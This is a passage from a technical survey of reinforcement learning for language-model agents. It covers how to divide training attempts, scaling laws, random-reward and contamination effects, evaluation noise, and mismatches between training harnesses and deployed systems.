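A developer who has settled on a method still has to decide how to spend the attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget as a product:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here C counts attempts instead of GPU-hours. B_p is the number of tasks in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each task, and M is the number of training steps. About a million attempts could be divided into 32 tasks with 16 attempts each for 2,048 steps, or 32 tasks with 512 attempts each for 64 steps. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to compare such divisions on mathematics problems, with three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

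The best number of attempts per task rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. With few attempts per task, the model improved quickly and then stalled, while more attempts gave slower but longer-lasting gains. On a set of easy problems, each of which the base model solved on 30% to 60% of attempts, the best number rose to about 512, and raising it to as many as 2,048 brought no further benefit. On a set of hard problems, each of which the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best number levelled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave a worse final result than fewer attempts did.

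With a fixed budget, smaller groups work better on hard problems, even though a rare success takes many attempts to find. Large groups use most of those attempts on problems the model never solves, so reducing the group size leaves room for more updates on the problems it can solve.

On the easy set, larger groups mainly raised the share of problems solved on all four attempts (pass^4), while on the hard set they mainly raised the share solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4). A developer who cares about dependability on familiar tasks might therefore choose a different group size from one who wants the agent to solve new tasks.

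The number of tasks per batch mattered less than the number of attempts per task. Changing the number of tasks moved the score by 1.9% on the easy set and 2.2% on the hard set, compared with 9.2% and 3.1% for the number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the number of attempts from the fitted curve, then using the smallest number of tasks that keeps training stable, and putting the remaining computing power into more steps. When hardware fixes the batch size and there is time for only a few steps, they favour more tasks and fewer attempts at each.

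Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, found that 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts per problem gave almost the same curve. The two results are compatible because Khatri and colleagues tried a much narrower range and kept the total batch fixed, so more attempts meant fewer problems.

Larger computing budgets also justified larger groups of attempts with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the best group size varied with the model and the training set. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, it fell from 512 attempts to 256 because the model began to overfit. Developers can apply the general rule, but they have to measure the best group size again for each model and set of tasks.

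### Predicting a different model

The ScaleRL formula has no term for model size. Khatri and colleagues fitted Scout's curve to Scout's own early results, and they could not have predicted its 71% ceiling from the smaller model's curve. They propose developing scaling laws that include model size as a next step.

The best evidence that scaling laws can work for reinforcement learning comes from games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch at Google DeepMind on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. From small runs they predicted the best network size, batch size and learning rate for larger ones. They checked the predictions at ten times the computing power, then used them to set up training at a hundred times. The best network size grew roughly as C^0.43 in Craftax and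 C^0.44 in Starpilot, where C is computing power. With ten times the computing power, the best network is therefore about 2.7 times as large and is trained on about 3.7 times as much play.

The average game score rose too unevenly to extrapolate, because the points a game awards do not track progress smoothly. To predict performance, Zheng and colleagues instead used Elo ratings, like those in chess. They had every pair of agents play the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The ratings rose by 224 points in Craftax and 241 in Starpilot for each tenfold increase in computing power. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 80% of the time. Elo ratings only compare agents with each other, so a hotel could not use them to work out what share of bookings an agent would get right.

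Over one stretch of the Craftax curve, however, the best network size shrank as computing power grew. Zheng and colleagues connect this to "ray interference", in which learning one part of a task hinders learning the others, and they argue against expecting scaling laws to hold in any given environment.

| Study | Prediction | Model | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate on held-out problems | The same model, trained for longer | 2 to 2.8 times the computing power |
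| Cheng and colleagues | Best number of attempts per task | The same model and tasks, with a larger budget | A curve fitted across the budgets tested; other models needed different values |
| Zheng and colleagues | Best network size and settings, and Elo rating | Larger networks, trained from scratch | 10 to 100 times the computing power |

Training gains are harder to predict across model sizes for language models because reinforcement learning starts from what pretraining produced. Even pretraining is less predictable than often assumed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models.

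### Behaviour that the model almost never produces

Pass-or-fail training works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, because it needs successes to reinforce. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the probability that a base model gives to successful behaviour before this training.

Clay and colleagues measured coverage directly in their film-quotation task by sampling each model 10,000 times before and after training:

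| Model | Parameters | Produced the quotation before | After pass-or-fail training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.31% | 0.71% |

Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B's 10% as a failure. The largest of the four models in the table learned nothing. When the researchers first taught the models the quotation by supervised training, even the smallest succeeded, going from 8% to 92.5%. The starting probability of the behaviour, not the number of parameters, explains these results. A method that fails on a small model may work on a larger one that already shows the behaviour occasionally, and the reverse can also happen.

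When Clay and colleagues instead gave partial credit based on how many single-character edits separated the model's text from the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. But models that already knew the quotation did worse with partial credit than with the strict reward, probably because near misses also earned points.

The same thing happened with a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved on 3.9% of attempts. Pass-or-fail training raised this only to 10.2%. When a second model gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the figure rose to 92.2%. However, Clay and colleagues trained and tested on one problem and built the reward from its known solution, and few real tasks come with a solution that detailed. In a version of the model that they had trained to avoid the answer, partial credit rose steadily while the share of correct answers stayed at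 zero.

Coverage has no single threshold. The mathematics problem started at 3.9% and stalled, while the quotation started at 3.5% and reached almost 100%.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

If training can only make occasional successes more frequent, the base model mainly determines how good the trained model can get, and more computing power will not raise that limit much. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes this premise as still debated. The case for it rests largely on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which base models caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem.

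The usual test of whether training enables a model to solve new problems is pass@k with a large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret the results. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at or below the base model's level, it has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already find. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solved in the same number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve.

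Pass@1 and pass@k can easily move in opposite directions. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%. If training on other problems lowers that 1% to 0.1%, the problem's pass@1 falls by less than a point, but its pass@256 falls to about 23%. Raising another problem's solve rate from 50% to 90% adds 40 points to its pass@1 but almost nothing to its pass@256.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, observed this pattern on mathematics. In their GRPO runs, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps. They attribute the drop to updates dominated by problems the model can already solve often, since these supply most of the successful attempts. Because all problems share the same weights, those updates also make correct solutions to other problems less likely. Cheng and colleagues found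 signs of similar interference. Even in their easy set, some problems were almost unsolved at the end of training, and larger groups made progress more even.

Nguyen and colleagues add that larger models tend to lose more at high k, but their results only partly support this. Their 7-billion-parameter model lost more than their 1.5-billion-parameter model on three of four benchmarks, including AIME 2025, where it lost 9.0 points and the smaller model lost 3.8. On AIME 2024, however, the larger model gained 2.9 points while the smaller one lost 8.1. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the smaller model lost more, 4.5 points against 3.9. Two models from one family are also too few to establish a trend with size.

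The losses also depend on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting what the base model could do. On Minerva, one of the four benchmarks, this raised the larger model's pass@256 from 66.9% to 71.7%, while GRPO lowered it to 60.7%. Pass@1 was also slightly higher than with GRPO. Together with Clay and colleagues' results on partial credit, this suggests that narrowing is a common effect of plain pass-or-fail training, not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

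Agents may differ from models that write a single answer, because they can use the result of one step to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents. They gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. After supervised training on the same 200 questions instead, the model solved 73. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, the base and reinforcement-trained models each solved 84.

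This is weak evidence for new abilities. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a question, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on coding, tool use, database queries and a grid game. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual steps were no better. When the trained and base versions of the smaller model chose a next step from the same situation, the trained version chose better in only 46.8% of cases in coding and 42.8% in the game. However, it was better at recovering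 from mistakes. Starting from the same error, it solved 38.5% of the coding tasks, against 22.9% for the base model, and 51.3% of the games, against 38.6%.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the agent better at stringing together steps that the base model was already reasonably likely to take. This is plausible because differences at each step multiply. If a successful attempt takes 30 steps and the base model is half as likely as the trained agent to take each one, it is about a billion times less likely to produce the whole sequence. On command-line tasks, they found that the trained agent's single actions were only slightly less likely under the base model than the base model's own, but the difference over a whole attempt was enormous. Some of that difference may come from wording, because the measurement over whole attempts includes the agent's written reasoning. If this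 account is right, both sides of the dispute have a point, because training adds the ability to complete the sequence using steps the base model already had.

An agent that succeeds by recovering from mistakes needs enough turns to do so. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of turns allowed, the trained agents' advantage over the base model shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better. Varying the turn limit during training improved results at all the limits tested. A gain measured with 50 turns may therefore be much smaller in a product that allows 10.

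## Why findings from small training studies often fail to hold elsewhere

Many published experiments on reinforcement learning train a small open model on mathematics problems for a few hundred steps. Some of their findings depend heavily on the particular model, prompt or test. The best-studied case is a 2025 result in which rewards that did not depend on the answer still made a model better at mathematics.

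### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO. Instead of using a verifier, they gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1, whether or not it was right. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any boxed answer raised it by 13.8.

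The result did not carry over to other model families. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that had worked on Qwen with very little supervision, and these often failed on the other families too. Since researchers usually used Qwen for this kind of work, a new reward could look successful there while doing little better than a random one.

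It is surprising that random rewards have any effect, because a coin flip is as likely to give a right answer a negative advantage as a positive one, so the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to the cap that GRPO places on each update. Under random rewards, once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, the cap on average pushes it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a cap of 20%. A token that starts at 85% cannot rise by a fifth, because that would take it past 100%, so the cap can only push it up. A token that starts at 50% can move too far in either direction, so the cap can push it up or down. The cap therefore favours tokens the model was already very likely to write.

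Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model couldn't run code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of those answers hadn't changed, a model that always wrote code would score about 61%, which accounts for roughly half of the accuracy gain from training. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

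Researchers still dispute the role of the cap. Without it, performance in Shao and colleagues' runs rose or fell by chance, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* uses the cap as its main explanation for the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the cap's effect is too small to explain them. It points instead to the strength of the model, since a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

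### Memorised questions and low starting scores

A month after the first result, *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposed instead that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and correctly answered 53.6% of all the questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions released in May 2025, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence of contamination, the presence of test material in the training data.

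To test whether contamination explained the gains, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, using 700 of each kind for training and 300 for validation. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The researchers conclude that the main cause was contamination and not Qwen's mathematical ability. The second part of that conclusion is too strong, because the new problems were not only unseen but also of a different kind, with long decimal answers and a graded reward. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing memorised questions from that of switching to a less familiar task.

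The study also found that part of the gain came from a low starting score. Developers usually wrap questions in a chat template, which is fixed text marking where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models have not been trained on this template, and it made Qwen's base models much less accurate. Much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as 300 training steps with random rewards did.

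Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the base model that Shao and colleagues trained at 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points above the starting score Shao and colleagues reported. Against that higher baseline, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14, so the random-reward gain falls from about three quarters of the correct-reward gain to less than half. This comparison is rough, because the trained models might also have scored higher in the second evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers, including Shao and colleagues', and found that most had underreported the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did under a proper evaluation.

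### Gains on questions the model had not seen

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards sometimes help even on unseen questions, so contamination is not the whole explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on several mathematics and logic benchmarks, including the Operation section of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, where neither model could complete a single truncated question.

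| Model | Test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% |

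Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation and also improved Llama's. *Mirage or Method?* attributes this to how well a model's existing abilities match the task, which it measures with pass@k. A model can improve with poor rewards if it often finds the right answer in several tries, but it needs correct rewards if it rarely does.

The single-attempt score poorly predicts which group a task falls into. Qwen scored higher on BBH than on Operation before training, but random rewards lowered its BBH score and raised its Operation score. Learning the expected answer format may explain some of the Operation gain, since rewarding wrong answers raised that score by 33.6 points, more than random rewards did. Correct rewards did best in every row of the table, so the verifier is still needed.

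### The prompts and the starting model

The results also depend on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied chat prompts. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the original gain, but training on the chat prompts barely improved accuracy on the MATH benchmark and lowered it on AMC, another set of competition problems. Their explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts make the model repeat its usual answers more consistently, which helps if those answers are mostly right. On a broad set, random rewards encourage almost any response to almost any request, so the model gradually loses what it had learned.

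Narrow prompts can also harm a model. When Clay and colleagues gave an OLMo 3 model random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its accuracy on GSM8K's school-level problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. All three collapsed when the prompts were broad. The Qwen comparison changed both the subject and the number of prompts, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

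Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the attempts it learns from. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of more specialised mid-training. Both learned from the same stored attempts at synthetic arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards. Mao and colleagues did this 16 times with attempts from the earlier version and 16 times with attempts from the later one.

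The later version gained more from both sets of attempts. With its own attempts, it improved by 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. With the earlier version's attempts, it improved by 4.5 points on average, compared with 0.6. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain these differences, because it was identical for both versions. The result with the later version's attempts is better evidence, because the 4.5-point average comes almost entirely from one run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and contributed about 4.2 points by itself.

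In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A later OLMo-2 version that started at 20.5% reached as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, its score never rose above 23%. Random rewards can evidently improve how a model approaches a type of task even when there is no problem to solve, but they don't do so reliably. Across twelve mid-training versions of OLMo-2, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

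Most of these explanations are compatible. Training with random rewards can strengthen what a model already tends to do, which for Qwen could include writing Python, following a familiar format and recalling memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) focuses on recall, but the gains on Operation and synthetic arithmetic show that recall cannot be the only cause. The prompts determine which habits the training strengthens, and a badly measured starting score makes the gain look larger than it is. The model's accuracy cannot be the only cause either, because Mao and colleagues' two learners responded differently to the same attempts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable verifiers, still calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models.

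None of these experiments trained an agent to use tools over many steps. A developer training such an agent could make a similar mistake, crediting a carefully designed reward for a gain that came from the model calling tools in the expected format more often.

### How much of a gain is noise

The AIME, a competition that many of these studies use as a test, has only 30 questions a year. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on questions of this kind and makes one attempt at each. The standard error of its score is

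$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. Any score between about 32% and 68% would be unsurprising. A comparison of two models is noisier still, because both scores vary.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | about 25 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | about 14 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | about 6 points |

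The last column uses the usual 95% threshold and treats the two scores as independent. If both models answer the same questions, a smaller gap can usually meet that threshold when the models are compared question by question.

Repeated attempts at the same questions remove only part of the noise. If p_i is the model's success rate on question i, n is the number of questions and K is the number of attempts at each, then

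$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right).$$

If a model solves half of all questions of a given kind 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its score on a 30-question test has a standard error of 9.1 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 points with ten. The error remains large because the score still depends heavily on which 30 questions are in the test. Adding questions would reduce it much more than adding attempts.

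Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this kind of noise by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests and recommend at least ten seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8.

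They then retested published models under the same conditions. The developers of Open-RS, a group of three models based on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024 over ten seeds, compared with 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, reached 37.0% and also improved on AIME 2025, from 22.3% to 30.3%.

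Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning also produced real gains on some tests. One resulting model, Oat-Zero, rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, far more than noise would explain. But on AIME 2025 it only went from 8.7% to 8.8%. The retests therefore show that gains on one mathematics test often don't appear on a newer one, but they don't show that reinforcement learning fails in small models.

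Testing one trained model many times also does not show how repeating the training would turn out. When Mao and colleagues trained the same OLMo-2 version eight times with random rewards, generating new attempts during training, four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and those four accounted for most of the average gain. If half of all runs succeed, a quarter of studies with three runs will see either three successes or three failures, and will probably report a consistent effect that does not exist.

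Researchers who train simulated robots ran into this problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed enough to look like they came from different algorithms. Mao and colleagues' results show that training language models isn't repeatable either, even though they start with far more knowledge than the simulated robots did.

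### A training step that helped one generation and hurt the next

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a similar case with agents. They trained models to work through a computer's command line, using 13,565 generated tasks and rewards based only on the outcome. Developers often train a model on example solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues found that training on the same existing example sets raised Qwen3 8B's score by as much as 9 points but lowered the newer Qwen3.5's score by as much as 10. They suggest that Qwen3.5 was already too good at such tasks to benefit.

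The final recipe therefore differs between the two generations. Qwen3 8B received supervised training first, which raised its score on the easier Terminal-Bench Lite from 5.0% to 9.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.8%. The Qwen3.5 models skipped supervised training and received only reinforcement learning. According to the blog post *Don't Just Look at 42.7%*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, the comparison covered only one model from each generation. This comparison is too small to show when supervised training stops helping, but it does show that advice based on one generation can be wrong for the next.

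The gains from reinforcement learning also varied between models. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rose from 15.5% to 24.6% and the 9-billion-parameter version from 20.5% to 29.6%. A 27-billion-parameter model rose only from 43.6% to 43.9%, which is well within the noise. That model was a Qwen3.6, so either its newer training or its size could explain the small gain. Ivison and colleagues favour the newer training as the explanation.

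Starting scores are at least as uncertain for agents as for mathematics models, because they also depend on the harness. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model scored from 29.0% to 49.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite across four harnesses. The blog post lists three scores for the untrained 27-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0: 39.6% in the earlier version of the paper, 44.9% in an outside researcher's test and 59.3% in Qwen's own documentation. If training had changed nothing, a developer who took the starting score from one source and the trained model's score from another could easily find a 15-point gain, or a loss.

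### Checks before applying a finding to a larger agent

A random-reward run is one of the most useful checks, because it shows how much improvement occurs without any information about which attempts succeeded. It takes about as much compute as one more training run. A fair comparison also requires testing the starting model with the prompt, template, output limit and harness that suit it best. If a better prompt gives the same improvement as training, the developer can use the prompt instead.

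The test tasks should be newer than the base model, or freshly generated. Ivison and colleagues looked for shared 13-word sequences between their training tasks and the Terminal-Bench tasks and found none. This makes copying between the two sets unlikely, but Qwen may still have seen the test tasks in pretraining. Contamination is also a concern for coding benchmarks.

A study should repeat the training with several seeds and report every run, since an average can hide one lucky result. The error bars in *Tmax* come from running each evaluation three times, so they don't capture differences between training runs. A study should also choose its final checkpoint using tasks other than those it reports results on. Ivison and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on Terminal-Bench Lite. This probably makes their scores on that test slightly too high, so their Terminal-Bench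 2.1 scores are safer to rely on.

The finding should then hold for a second model family, for the next generation of the first, and in a harness not used in training. *Tmax* does well on the last of these. Its 9-billion-parameter agent improved on Terminal-Bench Lite by 16.2 points in the harness it trained in and by 8.2 to 13.7 points in three others. Its score on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 46.2% to 55.3%.

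Even a finding that passes all these checks may not help a stronger model, as the 27-billion-parameter result shows. The remaining check is to train the model the developer intends to use, in its own harness, in two short runs with and without the new technique, keeping everything else the same. Both runs need to be long enough for their curves to start flattening, because an early lead can reverse, as Khatri and colleagues found.

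## How the deployed system differs from the training environment

Training a model in its deployment harness removes one difference between training and use, but others remain. Users phrase requests differently from benchmark writers, data changes over time, and real systems restrict what an agent may do. Even the harness is hard to match exactly, because a production harness does a lot between model calls.

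### What the harness does between model calls

In the simplest training setup, the trainer runs the agent itself. It sends the model the task, appends each action and tool result to the same text, and sends the whole text back for the next action. The trainer therefore has an exact record of the tokens the model read and wrote. In a production system, the harness builds a separate prompt for every call. As He and colleagues point out, the trainer then receives only a series of prompts and replies and has to reconstruct how they fit together.

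Suppose a coding agent spends an hour on a bug, and the harness does the following along the way:

1. The conversation nears the model's length limit, so the harness has a model summarise the early part and puts the summary in its place. Developers call this compaction. The policy now acts on the summary, and if the summary left out an error message, the policy can no longer see it.
2. A model call times out, so the harness sends the same prompt again. The model writes a different reply, and the harness uses only the second one.
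3. The harness calls the model in the background to write a memory note for later sessions. The note has no effect on the bug.

A common way to train on such attempts is to put a proxy between the harness and the model and record every call. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a trainer rebuilds the attempt from these logs. If the agent fixes the bug, GRPO gives the same positive advantage to everything the trainer counts as the policy's output, which can include the memory note and the reply that the harness threw away. If the trainer instead replays the final conversation, it pairs some actions with the wrong prompt, because the policy took them before compaction, when it could still read the full text.

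The rebuilt record can contain text the model never produced. If the model writes a tool call with a formatting mistake, the harness may repair it before storing it, and training on the stored version rewards the repair. Tokens can also change while the text stays the same. In He and colleagues' example, the model wrote "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but when the harness sent the text back, the software split it into "hav" and "ing". Some training systems put the original tokens back into the later prompt. This keeps the attempt in one piece but trains the next reply on a prompt the model never received. He and colleagues join two calls only when the tokens match exactly and otherwise start a new piece, which is one reason their coding attempts averaged 2.4 pieces each.

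To check how much these errors can matter, Li, Liu and colleagues computed one training update twice, once using only tokens they could trace to the policy and once using the full responses. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.076, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and the full-response update was 2.78 times as large. This single diagnostic doesn't show how much worse the resulting agent would be, but it suggests that the problem is not negligible. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that it would not show up in the reward curve.

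Their solution is to have the training system generate every reply itself, store the exact tokens, and reject any request it cannot attribute. They tested this with KCoder, a production command-line coding agent, on the tasks that Ivison and colleagues had published. With a new training algorithm, a 5-billion-parameter model solved 37 of 100 test tasks and a 10-billion-parameter model solved 44, compared with 34 and 41 with the standard algorithm. Both algorithms used the same harness and recording method, so these scores are not evidence about the harness. They are also weak evidence about the algorithms, because the three-point differences are less than one standard error (about 4.8 points) and each result comes from a single training run.

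He and colleagues leave the same question open. Their 14.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified came from training in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness popular with researchers, and they did not train a second model in a different harness. They did compare ways of handling attempts that arrive in several pieces. Calculating both advantages and average losses by attempt gave a validation score of 38.2%, compared with 35.0% when they did neither. Calculating only the advantages by attempt gave 33.1%. With 400 held-out tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so these differences could be noise.

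### Switching compaction off, or training it

KCoder has a training mode that switches off automatic summaries (compaction), memory, retries and all other background calls. If the conversation becomes too long, the turn ends with an error. An automatic test confirms that one tool call and its follow-up cause exactly two requests to the model. The training mode makes the training record reliable, but it also means that the model never practises working from a summary. Li, Liu and colleagues use the same program file in training and deployment, but they acknowledge that the two are not equivalent when users have compaction or memory switched on.

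Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model in the same harness that its users have, with equivalent tools, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The model is also trained to summarise its own work when it fills its context window, and it continues from the summary. Every token it wrote, including the summary, receives the final reward of the attempt, so a summary that omits something important tends to receive a low reward. Cursor reports that this method consistently led to fewer errors than summarising with a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which uses the same underlying model, Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

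The Chinese technology company Kuaishou used attempts from production harnesses at an earlier stage, in supervised training. In *KAT-Coder Technical Report*, Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected attempts by early versions of their model in coding tools such as Claude Code and Cline. They split each attempt wherever compaction or a change of mode had broken the conversation, then trained on each piece separately. They kept failed tool calls in the context but excluded them from the training loss, so the model could learn from the recovery without being trained to repeat the failed call.

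The finished KAT-Coder scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, slightly above the 72.7% that Zhan and colleagues list for Claude 4 Sonnet. Because the model went through four stages of training, the score doesn't show how much the production data helped.

### What happens when the tools change

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao et al., 2026) directly measured the effect of changing the harness. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, changes the harness while training the model. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-9B, a minimal harness and 1,058 bug-fixing tasks. A stronger model read the agent's attempts and proposed new tools and "hooks", which are messages triggered automatically by specific events. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised the pass rate or the share of attempts usable for training, without lowering either.

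Some of these changes automated work that the agent had stopped doing. For example, the agent ran fewer tests later in training, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. The stronger model then changed the tool that prepares the final patch so that it ran related tests automatically.

After training, Tang, Tao and colleagues tested the same weights with and without the new tools and hooks. They also ran both tests on a model trained only in the minimal harness.

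| Harness in training | Harness in testing | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Minimal | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Minimal | With new tools | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| With new tools | Minimal | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| With new tools | With new tools | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

Taking the tools away from the model that had trained with them lowered its score by 4.7 to 7.7 points. Part of this loss reflects the tools' usefulness rather than a mismatch with training, because they added 2.0 to 5.3 points even for the model that had trained without them. The remaining 2.4 to 2.8 points are the extra benefit of having trained with the tools. In the minimal harness, the two models scored almost the same, so training with extra tools did not make the agent worse at working without them.

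*Tmax* fits this pattern. The gains of Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent were smaller in unfamiliar harnesses but did not disappear. Both results come from models of about the same size on programming tasks. Tang, Tao and colleagues trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

Help that exists only during training can do more harm. In another experiment, Tang, Tao and colleagues gave the agent hints that named the code to change. The agent succeeded more often in training, but scored only 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified once the hints were removed. Plain GRPO without hints reached 47.8%, though it used twice as many attempts. Attempts were 41% shorter with the hints, probably because the agent no longer had to find the faulty code itself. An agent trained with hints that explained a repair strategy without naming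 any code did much better, scoring 52.2% once the hints were removed.

### Permissions

An agent in training can often do things that a deployed agent cannot. KCoder runs in its most permissive mode during training, with no approval prompts, and on command-line tasks it has full administrator rights. This is reasonable in an isolated virtual machine that the trainer deletes afterwards. In deployment, a person may have to approve a command and may refuse. An agent that never had a command refused in training has had no chance to learn whether to ask, stop or try another way.

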